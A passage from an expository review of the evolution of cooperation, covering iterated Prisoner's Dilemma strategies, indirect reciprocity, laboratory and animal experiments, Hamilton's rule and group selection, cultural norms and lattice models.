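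A year later they let players also consider their own previous move, and a different strategy usually won. A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 points and changes one that earned 1 or 0. After a mistake, two such players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, as the table shows. A player who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator keeps defecting, which stops such cooperators from becoming common and letting defectors spread. Ninety per cent of the simulations reached steady cooperation, and in more than 90 per cent of those the population used strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift.

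Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against unconditional defectors because it cooperates with them every second round, giving them 5 and 1 in turn. Their average of 3 equals what two players using win-stay, lose-shift each earn, so the strategy has no payoff advantage to keep defectors out. It is safer in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where a defector averages only 1.5 against it and a cooperating pair earns 2 each. More generally, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that b must be more than twice c for the strategy to resist invasion.

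The result also depends on whether players make mistakes. When the economist Bruce Linster ran similar simulations in which players followed their rules exactly, grim trigger was usually the most common strategy. When players make mistakes, grim trigger does poorly because a single accidental defection ends cooperation.

### Reputation among many partners

In 1990 the sociologists Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie studied how cooperation changes when people also learn how their partners have treated others. They compared actors whose partners know only how they themselves have been treated with actors whose partners learn about every defection, either at once or after a delay. Cooperation is easier to sustain the sooner partners learn about defections.

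For example, a trader might deal with four customers in rotation, one per round, where each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Customers who know that she has cheated anyone will always defect against her. If the customers never talk, she can cheat all four before anyone retaliates. If news of the first defection reaches everybody before the next round, she can cheat only once. If she can cheat for m rounds before retaliation begins, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when δ to the power m is 1/2 or more.

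| Rounds before retaliation | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

The trader has the same payoffs and opportunities in each case, and only the ties among her customers differ. The result interests sociologists because it makes the structure of a social network a cause of cooperation. Economists now study similar questions. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of their models, stresses the structure of interactions, the information people have and the rewards and punishments they can use.

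Biologists call helping that depends on reputation *indirect reciprocity*. Nowak and Sigmund proposed an influential model of it in 1998. To derive the basic condition, suppose that nobody meets the same partner twice and that everyone helps unless they know the other person is a defector. They recognise a defector with probability q. A helper receives b and loses c each time, for a net gain of b − c. A rare defector loses nothing and receives b only from people who do not recognise them, for an average of b(1 − q). Helpers do better if q is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, people must recognise a defector more than a third of the time.

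This condition closely resembles the one for direct reciprocity, with the chance of knowing someone's reputation replacing the chance of another round. Relying on reputation creates a new problem if observers see only whether someone helped, because a person who rightly refuses to help a defector then looks like a defector too. People who care about their own reputation therefore have a reason to help defectors. Later models avoid this by letting observers consider the recipient's reputation when they judge a refusal, but observers must then know and remember more.

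### Zero-determinant strategies

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found that one player can control the relation between both players' long-run scores. They called the strategies that do this *zero-determinant*, after a step in their proof. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The strategy in the following table fixes the partner's average payoff at 2, whatever the partner does.

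| Previous round | Partner's payoff | Chance that the player now cooperates | Change from the player's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Only the partner defected | 5 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| Only the player defected | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 |

The last column shows the expected change in the player's level of cooperation, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. If both cooperated, for example, the player's level goes from 1 to an expected 3/4, a change of −1/4. Every entry equals (2 − the partner's payoff)/4. Over a very long game these changes must average zero, because the number of switches from cooperation to defection can differ from the number of switches back by at most one, so the partner's payoff must average 2. Hilbe and colleagues give a general proof along these lines.

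Other zero-determinant strategies are extortionate. In one, the player cooperates with probability 7/8, 7/16, 3/8 and 0 after the same four outcomes. This guarantees that the player's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is twice the partner's. The partner does best by always cooperating and then averages 2.25, while the extortioner averages 3.5. Remembering more rounds does not help the partner. Tit for tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, and it gives both players the same average payoff.

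Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner for an extortioner. An "evolutionary" player adjusts their own behaviour to raise their score and will eventually give in to extortion. A player with a theory of mind realises that the extortioner might change strategy, and can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

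Here "evolutionary" describes one adaptable individual facing one fixed opponent. In biologists' models, a successful strategy spreads through a population and increasingly meets copies of itself. Hilbe and colleagues point out that when two extortioners meet, each gets only the payoff for mutual defection. In their simulations, natural selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a single opponent matters more than getting a high score.

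Extortioners could still help cooperation to begin. In a population of unconditional defectors, they do as well as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them if the population is large enough. Extortion could also last when the two players belong to different species. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes living in them. When the microbes evolved much faster than the hosts, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating, and the hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the gains.

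*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that certain generous zero-determinant strategies do well in populations. Two players who use them cooperate fully. If a partner defects, both earn less than they would from full cooperation, but the generous player loses more. In simulations of the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and 100 players, populations that began with extortion evolved towards generosity.

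Too much generosity is risky because, under weak selection in a population of 100, a generous strategy can resist every alternative only if its partner loses at least 51 per cent as much as the generous player. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies based on the previous round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust strategies as expected by chance. Stewart and Plotkin also found strategies that could replace win-stay, lose-shift.

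Extortion can work against people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computers that used extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long and the participants knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, since people have little reason to hold out against a program that will not change its strategy.

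### What people do in repeated games

To test the theory, economists usually tell participants the probability that the game will continue after each round, then use a random draw to decide whether it does. Each participant plays several games, with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and about 157,000 choices.

Experience turned out to be essential. In a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, people played only one game at each continuation probability, and raising the probability had only a modest effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the later data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with the same payoffs:

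| Continuation probability | Observed in 1978 | Estimate for a first game | Estimate for a fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 19% | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 36% | 62% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate at fairly similar rates whether or not they are likely to meet the same player again. With practice, they cooperate much less in short games and more in long ones. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) reported that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience whenever it could not be an equilibrium.

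Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, many people defect. By the seventh game, 49 per cent cooperated in the first round if cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent if it could not. The grim-trigger threshold does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, but people cooperate less when S is low. They may be unsure whether their partner will cooperate, and the lower S is, the more they lose if they cooperate and their partner defects.

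Economists measure this risk by comparing grim trigger with unconditional defection. They call cooperation *risk dominant* when grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use either strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires δ to be at least 0.6. By the seventh game, 56 per cent of people cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 16 per cent where it was not. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for someone who thought the partner would probably defect.

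At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile if a player thinks there is at least a 1/17 chance that the partner uses grim trigger. Tit for tat must make up the same share of a population before it can spread among defectors. The two thresholds are equal because grim trigger and tit for tat earn the same payoffs against themselves and against unconditional defectors. Economists interpret the 1/17 as one person's confidence, while biologists interpret it as how common a type is. A persuasive speech could raise the confidence of every player in a laboratory at once, but in the biologist's model the first reciprocators have to become common enough in some other way.

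People's strategies are harder to identify than their moves. When two players cooperate throughout, researchers can't see how either would have responded to a defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also asked people to specify complete strategies. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each of the three most important strategies at two values of R, with the other payoffs equivalent to T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12.

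| R | δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 53 | 6 | 5 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 47 | 10 | 10 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 14 | 17 | 39 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 25 | 36 | 19 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 12 | 35 | 30 |

When R is 32, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.72. A δ of 0.75 barely meets this condition, and defection is still the most common choice. In 15 of 17 sets of conditions from six papers, these three strategies accounted for most behaviour. Win-stay, lose-shift, which was very successful in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, was never common.

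Most of this cooperation seems to be strategic. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, people could choose different moves for the last round and for earlier ones, and they cooperated less in the last. Few returned a partner's cooperation when they knew the game was ending. In another experiment, people who gave more money to a stranger cooperated more in repeated games only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. This suggests that concern for others matters more when self-interest gives no reason to cooperate.

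People also learn from their partners. Someone whose previous partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore develop different habits if their early experiences differ.

### Testing reciprocity in animals

Biologists have to infer reciprocity from when animals help. Leimar and McNamara define reciprocity strictly, as a continuing exchange between two individuals in which each could gain immediately by cheating and each deters the other from cheating by withholding help if it does. They point out that neither of the non-human examples in Trivers's 1971 paper meets this definition.

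Trivers's first example was a large fish, such as a grouper, that lets a smaller fish clean it and then does not eat the cleaner. The cleaning benefits both fish. The grouper spares the cleaner because it may need cleaning again, so it is protecting a useful partner rather than returning a favour. His other example was birds that warn of predators. A caller can gain if the predator catches nothing and stops hunting in the area, even if no other bird calls in return. According to Leimar and McNamara, Trivers claimed that reciprocity in the strict sense was important only in humans.

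In 1987 Manfred Milinski tested sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes approach a predator in pairs, apparently to inspect it. He placed a single stickleback facing a larger predatory fish, in a tank with one of two mirrors. One mirror made the stickleback's reflection seem to swim alongside it, like a cooperating partner. The other was angled so that the reflection seemed to fall behind. The sticklebacks went closer to the predator with the first mirror, and Milinski concluded that they were using tit for tat. But a fish that simply prefers to stay near company would behave the same way, and Leimar and McNamara consider it unclear whether inspection is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

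In experiments with blue jays, researchers controlled the payoffs by rewarding pairs of birds with food. The jays learned to cooperate when cooperating brought more food whatever the partner did, but not when the rewards formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. In later work, jays sustained cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after learning to cooperate in an easier game and only when the experimenters removed the effect of waiting for rewards. An animal that gives little weight to delayed food is much like a person playing with a low δ.

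Rats have produced more favourable results. In *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation* (Viana, Gordo and colleagues, 2010), rats chose between the two arms of a maze, one of which counted as cooperation. The payoffs were six food pellets for T, four pellets for R, one pinch of the tail for P and three pinches for S. The experimenters controlled the choices of a second rat. Five rats cooperated about 60 per cent of the time when this partner followed tit for tat, while another five cooperated only 20 per cent of the time with a partner that moved at random. When the researchers lowered R to two pellets, cooperation against tit for tat fell to 34 per cent.

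Viana and colleagues conclude that rats have the mental abilities that reciprocity requires. In their experiment, rats learned to cooperate with a partner that reciprocated, but did not withhold help from one that defected. They cooperated 42 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 49 per cent after cooperating with a defector and 84 per cent after mutual defection. The rats appear to have learned which sequence of moves brings food. Leimar and McNamara report that in most comparable experiments, rats largely fail to cooperate. In one exception, both rats cooperated in almost half of the trials, but their moves did not match tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift.

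The best-known case from outside such games is the vampire bat, which can starve after a few nights without blood. Well-fed bats regurgitate blood for hungry ones. In 2013, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported that they had kept 20 captive bats from feeding, one at a time, on 48 days and recorded which others fed them. How much food a bat had received from a partner predicted how much it gave that partner much better than relatedness did. This is good evidence that unrelated bats help each other, but it doesn't alone show that bats refuse to feed partners that don't reciprocate, because pairs that spend much time together might also feed each other more. Leimar and McNamara accept that some form of reciprocity may contribute, along with help for relatives and choice of partners, but note that the bats' many relationships do not resemble a two-player repeated game.

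### Pseudo-reciprocity and biological markets

Organisms can exchange benefits without any need to punish cheating. Some plants produce nectar that attracts ants, and the ants protect the plant by attacking other insects. The plant uses resources to make the nectar, but the ants are foraging for themselves and would gain nothing by leaving the other insects alone. The biologist Richard Connor called this *pseudo-reciprocity*, in which one individual invests in another and benefits from what the other then does in its own interest. In strict reciprocity, by contrast, the partner would do better in the short term by taking the help and giving nothing back.

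Organisms with many possible partners can also choose the one that offers most. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein called such a system a *biological market*. Ants can visit the plants or insects with the richest secretions, and fungi and plant roots trade minerals for carbohydrates. An individual that makes a poor offer then loses its partner, even if nobody retaliates. Being able to leave can also help cheats, who can exploit one partner after another unless new partners are hard to find or others can recognise them.

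Cleaner fish show how these explanations overlap. They eat parasites from larger fish but prefer to bite off the mucus that protects their clients' skin. This cheating is common, and clients respond by leaving or chasing the cleaner. Because cleaning is a market, an economist might expect cleaners to provide worse service when more clients want it. A model that included how cleaners search for parasites predicted that service could get better or worse, and a field experiment did not confirm the economist's expectation.

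Leimar and McNamara observe that biologists increasingly consider such alternatives. They cite a review that found firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies to be rare, but they do not regard the question as settled. Some of the best evidence for the strict form comes from pied flycatchers, which gather to drive owls away from their nests. In 2008, Indriķis Krams and colleagues temporarily captured some birds so that they could not help their neighbours. When an owl later appeared near the captured birds' nests, the neighbours usually helped only those who had helped before. The experiment tested whether birds withhold help, which a simple record of who helps whom does not. Leimar and McNamara still mention other reasons for joining a mob, since birds that arrive later face less risk, and they benefit if the predator leaves the area.

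Carter argued in *The reciprocity controversy* (2014) that reciprocity seems rare mainly because biologists have narrowed its meaning. Trivers's original idea was broad, but later researchers looked for animals that played something like tit for tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A bat that feeds several companions over many months might stop helping those that give little, without ever retaliating for a single refusal. Carter is right that failing to find tit for tat does not rule out this broader reciprocity. But several of the rival explanations could also account for balanced giving, so researchers who adopt the broader meaning still have to show that an animal gives less when its partner stops helping.

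## Relatives and groups: cooperators who meet cooperators

Reciprocators keep track of what others have done and help those who cooperate. Cooperators who help everyone without keeping track can also do well if most of those they meet are cooperators.

### When helping spreads

Suppose that members of a large population play the donation game, and that a proportion r of their meetings are with their own type while the rest are random. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is always r, however common cooperators are. The expected payoffs are:

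- cooperators: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- defectors: b(1 − r)x

Cooperators therefore earn rb − c more than defectors, and they spread if rb > c. In the replicator equation, rb − c takes the place of −c:

rate of change of x = (rb − c) x(1 − x)

If meetings are random, r is zero and cooperation declines as before. If r is positive, cooperators receive more help than defectors, so the benefit b no longer cancels out when their payoffs are compared.

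With b = 3 and c = 1, r must be more than 1/3 for helping to spread. For full siblings r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5 and helping spreads. For first cousins r is 1/8, so rb is 0.375 and helping dies out. Selection would favour helping cousins only if the benefit were more than eight times the cost.

William Hamilton published this condition, known as Hamilton's rule, in 1964. The derivation above counts the help that each individual receives, whereas Hamilton counted the effects of what each individual does. He subtracted the cost to the actor's own reproduction and added the benefit to the relative, multiplied by r. The total, −c + rb, is the act's effect on the actor's *inclusive fitness*. Both methods give the same condition.

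### What r measures

In genetic terms, r measures how much better than chance an individual's own genes predict those of its partner. It is not the proportion of genes the two share, since even unrelated members of a species have most of their genes in common. Suppose a simple organism inherits each gene from one of its two parents at random. Two siblings have a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the same parent's copy. Otherwise, one sibling's copy doesn't help predict the other's. If 90 per cent of the population carries a gene for helping, a carrier's sibling has it with a probability of 95 per cent and a non-carrier's sibling with a probability of 45 per cent. The difference between these probabilities is r, and it would still be 1/2 if the gene were rare.

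Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, point out that the rule requires only non-random meetings, and that relatives are just one source of them. Animals may recognise their kin, or stay near their birthplace and so live among relatives. Physicists' models of players on a grid produce assortment in a similar way. In principle, a single gene could also give its carriers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and make them help others with the same mark. John Maynard Smith coined the term *kin selection* in 1964. According to West and colleagues, some biologists apply it only to shared ancestry, while most include such "greenbeard" genes.

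Relatives who live near each other also compete with each other for food and space. In 1992, Peter Taylor and, separately, David Sloan Wilson and colleagues showed that in some simple models this competition entirely cancels the benefit of helping neighbours. Even a high r does not favour helping if each offspring that a helper saves takes the place of another relative's offspring. The b and c in the rule therefore have to include the effects of this competition.

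Assortment can also help reciprocity to begin. Ale and colleagues consider reciprocators who recognise defectors with probability q and refuse to help them. A few reciprocators can spread among defectors if r(b − c) > (1 − r)(1 − q)c. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3 if they never recognise defectors, but only 1/9 if they recognise them three-quarters of the time. Helping could then spread among first cousins, for whom r is 1/8. If r is zero, even reciprocators who recognise most defectors cannot spread from small numbers.

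### Groups that grow at different rates

Some biologists explain the same outcome by comparing groups. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their reproduction because groups that fail to do so exhaust their food and die out. Field studies instead found that animals reproduced at the rate that gave them the most surviving offspring. Maynard Smith calculated in 1976 that this kind of group selection fails if each group sends out more than one successful migrant.

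In the 1970s Wilson and others developed a different version, in which individuals interact in small groups for part of their lives and the groups then contribute offspring to a common population. Suppose the members of two groups of 1,000 play the donation game with random partners from their own group, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each individual's number of offspring is one plus its payoff.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
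|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 900 (90%) | 100 (10%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.54 |
| Size of the next generation | 2,800 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 2,430 (86.8%) | 30 (2.5%) | 2,460 (61.5%) |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups because the defectors in each receive the same help without giving any. The cooperators' share of the whole population still rises from 50 to 61.5 per cent, because the group with more cooperators grows much faster.

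This cannot continue if the groups stay separate, since defectors would eventually take over each of them. It also cannot continue if the offspring form new large groups at random, because every group would then have about 61.5 per cent cooperators, no group would grow faster than another, and cooperation would decline. It can continue only if the offspring regroup so that cooperators are again concentrated in some groups, for example because relatives stay together.

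### Weak altruism

In this example, all of a cooperator's help goes to others, but in many models of group selection she also gets a share of the benefit. Wilson calls her act weakly altruistic if it leaves her worse off than the rest of her group. In the pairs described earlier, such an act benefits the cooperator herself, so it spreads even if partners meet at random.

In larger groups, cooperation may be a sacrifice. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 3, which all four members of her group share equally. She gets back only 0.75, for a net loss of 0.25. The other three members gain 2.25 between them, so cooperation spreads only if r, her relatedness to them, is above 0.25/2.25, or 1/9.

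West and colleagues follow the biologist Alan Grafen in denying that weak altruism is always altruism. Grafen argued that a gene's spread depends on how well its carriers do compared with the whole breeding population, not only with those they interact with. Comparing individuals only within their group leaves out any benefit that all members share equally, which makes an act that benefits the actor overall look like a sacrifice.

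Comparing groups can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that a gene improves eyesight and affects nobody but its carrier. Groups that happen to have more carriers will grow faster, so a calculation like the one above would attribute part of the gene's success to selection between groups, even though that success does not depend on the group.

### Two descriptions of one process?

Hamilton's rule gives the same result for the two groups in the table. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a defector meets one with probability 0.18. The difference, r, is 0.64, so rb − c is 0.64 × 3 − 1 = 0.92. This equals the difference between the cooperators' average of 2.46 offspring and the defectors' 1.54.

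The number 0.64 is also the fraction of the trait's variance that lies between groups. The variance in the whole population is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share of cooperators differs from the average by 0.4, so the variance between groups is 0.4² = 0.16, or 64 per cent of the total. In this model, a high r is the same thing as a concentration of cooperators in certain groups.

West and colleagues conclude that kin selection and the newer form of group selection are "mathematically identical". They report that the two methods have given the same answer whenever biologists have applied both to a problem, and that kin selection can explain every case that group selection explains. They still prefer kin selection because its models are usually easier to build, relatedness (r) is easier to measure, and the method separates an individual's gains through its own offspring from its gains through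 relatives. Kin selection has also been especially successful in predicting the proportions of males and females that social insects produce.

Wilson accepts the equivalence but thinks biologists should use both methods. Comparing groups splits the change in the table into two parts. If each group had grown as it did but kept its original mixture, cooperators would have risen from 50 to 66 per cent. Selection within the groups lowered this to 61.5 per cent. The formula rb − c does not provide these two numbers, which a biologist needs to work out what would happen if groups lasted longer before mixing.

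### When payoffs do not simply add up

Both calculations rely on the donation game. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cost of cooperating depends on what the partner does. If a proportion r of meetings are with the same type and the rest are random, cooperators earn 2r − (1 − r)(1 + x) more than defectors, where x is the proportion of the population who cooperate. When r is 0.4, this is 0.2 − 0.6x, so cooperation spreads when fewer than a third of the population cooperate and declines when more do. This could not happen with fixed b and c, because the sign of rb − c does not depend on x.

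*Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* (2025) reports a similar contrast for siblings. In the donation game, Hamilton's rule determines whether cooperators take over. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, cooperators and defectors may coexist, or the outcome may depend on how common each is at the start.

The usual way to keep the rule is to redefine b and c. As *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (2016) explains, researchers fit a linear equation that predicts each individual's fitness from its own genes and those of its partners. The fitted effect of the individual's own genes gives −c, and the effect of its partners' genes gives b. The direction of selection then always agrees with rb > c. With r = 0.4 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fitted values are:

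| Share of cooperators | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.71 | 1.29 | 1.49 | Spreads |
| One-third | 3.57 | 1.43 | 1.43 | Stays the same |
| Close to 1 | 3.29 | 1.71 | 1.31 | Declines |

The rule is correct in every row, but b and c change with the population although the payoffs do not. The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that this is a sign of using the wrong equation. He allows additional terms, including one that applies only when both partners cooperate. In this example, an individual's fitness starts at 1. It falls by 1 if the individual cooperates, rises by 4 if the partner does, and falls by a further 1 if both do. Cooperation then spreads if

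4r − [r + (1 − r)x] > 1

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates. The 4 and the two 1s are the same for every population, and only r and x describe who meets whom. David Queller proposed a rule with this extra term in 1985. Van Veelen's framework generates a rule with any number of such terms, and the original rule is the special case in which they are all zero.

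He accepts that the standard rule, with fitted values, always gives the right direction of selection, but he objects that this is no reason to prefer it. A cruder rule that ignores partners, and predicts that cooperation will spread if cooperators have more offspring than defectors, is never wrong either. Biologists use Hamilton's rule because it explains why cooperators have more offspring, and it no longer does so when b and c each stand for a mixture of effects.

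In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), van Veelen showed that the rule can fail if the cost is defined as what a cooperator would have gained by defecting, and the benefit as what the partner would have lost. In the example with r = 0.4, suppose that 20 per cent cooperate. A cooperator's partner is then another cooperator 52 per cent of the time. Cooperating costs 1.52 on average and gives the partner 3.48, so rb is 1.39. This is less than the cost, so by the rule cooperation should not spread. But it does, because cooperators average 1.56 and defectors 1.48.

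This affects the claim that group selection is always kin selection, which van Veelen rejected in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020). Suppose that groups of three attempt a task that succeeds only if all three help. Helping costs 1, success gives each member 5, and half the population are helpers. If groups form at random, a helper has two helpful partners a quarter of the time and gains 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 on average, so helping spreads. If instead three-quarters of the groups have exactly two helpers and the rest have none, no group succeeds and helping declines. In both populations, a helper's partner is as likely to be a helper as a non-helper's partner is, so r is zero. Fitting b and c separately to each population would make Hamilton's rule hold, but the fitted "cost" would be −0.25 in the first and 1 in the second. The equivalence therefore either fails or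 holds only because the researcher adjusts b and c to fit each case.

### Replies to van Veelen

The journal *eLife* published the referees' comments with van Veelen's paper. One referee rejected the project, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact, so the extra terms could not improve it. Another objected that many users of the rule only want to describe a past change, not to infer its cause. That referee thought problems begin when those users go on to make predictions or causal claims. The same referee later agreed that van Veelen had never denied that the standard rule is exact.

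Van Veelen's argument is stronger when biologists treat b and c as the effects of a behaviour. If cooperators are rare in the example above, a biologist who measured b and c as 3.71 and 1.29 and assumed these values were fixed would expect cooperators to take over, but they would stop spreading at a third of the population. The standard rule is enough to describe what happened in a single generation.

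His rule does not forecast evolution, however. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, the mathematician Benjamin Allen (2025) welcomes it but notes that, as with the standard version, biologists must already know the change in gene frequency to apply it to data. Its advantage is that the fitted numbers describe the interaction better. A third referee doubted that field biologists could estimate so many numbers, since they rarely measure even b and c. They more often compare species or colonies to see whether closer relatives help each other more. Van Veelen agrees that this prediction holds in many models, but he criticises 12 studies that set out to test whether Hamilton's rule is true, because the rule cannot be false when its costs and benefits are fitted.

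*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* defends the older approach by crediting it with testable predictions about sex ratios, how harmful parasites are, and signals between parents and offspring. These predictions are a good reason for biologists to keep using the approach to form hypotheses, but they do not answer van Veelen's point about what b and c mean when payoffs are not additive.

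### Norms instead of genes

Social scientists apply similar reasoning to behaviour that people learn from each other. Here, r measures how much more likely a person who follows a norm is to deal with others who follow it, and "offspring" are the people who adopt the norm. A childless teacher can pass a norm on to many people, so a norm may spread even if it causes its followers to have fewer children.

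Because people can change their norms, r no longer depends on ancestry. Suppose that a fifth of each group in the earlier table moves to the other group. If cooperation is genetic, the groups go from 90 and 10 per cent cooperators to 74 and 26 per cent, and r falls from 0.64 to 0.23, which is too low for cooperation to spread when b = 3 and c = 1. If cooperation is a norm and newcomers adopt local habits, the groups stay as different as before and r stays at 0.64, although just as many genes have moved.

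Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, in *Culture‐Gene Coevolution, Large‐Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, base a theory of human cooperation on social learning. People tend to copy the successful, the prestigious and the majority. A prestigious person can introduce a norm, and conformity can then preserve it. Rewards, reputations and sanctions may also discourage people from breaking it. Different groups settle on different norms, and *cultural group selection* occurs when groups with more advantageous norms conquer others, grow faster, or attract migrants or imitators.

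In the example with two groups, cooperators lost ground inside each group, but once a group enforces a norm, a person who breaks it does worse than one who follows it, so cooperation no longer declines within the group. Competition between groups then selects among stable arrangements, as if some groups playing a stag hunt had settled on hunting stags and others on chasing hares. Chudek and colleagues doubt that people usually choose the better arrangement by foresight, because people are bad at predicting complex outcomes and leaders often have their own interests.

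They argue that genetic evolution could not have the same effect, because individuals do not acquire genes by copying the majority, and genetic change from one stable arrangement to another would take too long. They also note that many primates live in small, stable groups with relatives but do not cooperate on a human scale, so kinship and repeated meetings cannot fully explain human cooperation.

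Evidence for cultural group selection comes from history, field studies and the laboratory. Joseph Soltis and colleagues used records from New Guinea to estimate that conquest, the slowest form of such selection, could spread a norm in 500 to 1,000 years. Raymond Kelly argued that the Nuer expanded at the expense of the Dinka, both peoples of what is now South Sudan, partly because the two held different beliefs about bride-price. In an experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, participants moved to groups whose rules brought higher payoffs and adopted the norms they found there. The experiment is the most direct evidence that institutions can spread in this way. The historical cases show that some groups replaced others, but the winners may also have had more people or better land.

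West and colleagues object that imitation explains how people come to cooperate but not why cooperators are successful enough for others to imitate. They add, as they do about Gintis's model, that a cooperator may gain personally from her group's success. In another model they discuss, groups compete in pairs for territory, and a single cooperator may decide which group wins. They raise the same objection to explanations of costly punishment that rely on competition between groups.

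In Chudek and colleagues' theory, the genetic advantage comes from the learning itself. Copying others is useful on average, so natural selection favoured it, even though people who copy will sometimes acquire norms that harm them. The theory can therefore explain why groups enforce food taboos and painful rituals much as they enforce cooperation, although these norms may benefit nobody.

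## Lattices and networks: the physicists' models and their tests with people

In physicists' models, each player occupies a site on a grid or network, plays only its neighbours and may copy a neighbour's strategy. Because strategies spread only between neighbours, cooperators come to have more cooperators around them than defectors do, even if players cannot recognise relatives or remember what others have done.

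### How a game on a lattice runs

Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 model starts with a cooperator or a defector on every site of a square grid. In the version they studied most, each player plays its eight neighbours and itself. May's account, *Necessity and Chance*, justifies self-play by treating each site as the territory of an organised group.

In each generation, all players add up their payoffs from these nine games. Each site then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the eight neighbours. All sites are updated at the same time, and nothing is random.

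A cooperator gets 1 from another cooperator, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. A player's score therefore depends only on its own strategy and on how many cooperators it plays against.

| Player | Cooperators it plays, including itself | Score | Score if T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator deep inside a cluster | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on a straight border | 6 | 6 | 6 |
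| Defector on a straight border | 3 | 3T | 5.7 |
| Defector at the corner of a block of defectors | 5 | 5T | 9.5 |

A defector on a straight border scores 3T and the cooperators next to it score 6, so cooperators take over the whole row of defectors in front of them when T is less than 2. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches more cooperators and scores 5T. When T is more than 1.8, this exceeds even the 9 scored by a cooperator deep inside a cluster, so defectors spread from corners.

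Between 1.8 and 2, clusters of both types keep growing, colliding and breaking up. Cooperators hold about 31.8 per cent of the sites, almost regardless of how the game began. Nowak and May derived this figure, 12 ln 2 − 8, for the symmetrical pattern that grows from a single defector among cooperators. May wrote that they did not know why it also fits the irregular patterns.

### How the simplified payoffs weaken the dilemma

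Most physicists who followed Nowak and May kept their payoffs of R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation T above 1. They usually write the temptation as b, although b also stands for the benefit in the donation game. These payoffs leave only the temptation to vary, but they make the game a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperators on the edge of a cluster lose nothing to neighbouring defectors.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in Nowak and May's model, a cooperator on a straight border scores 6 × 3 = 18. The defector opposite scores 3 × 5 from cooperators and 6 × 1 from defectors, for a total of 21, so cooperators cannot advance. Defectors can spread from a corner, where they score 29 against a cooperator's maximum of 27.

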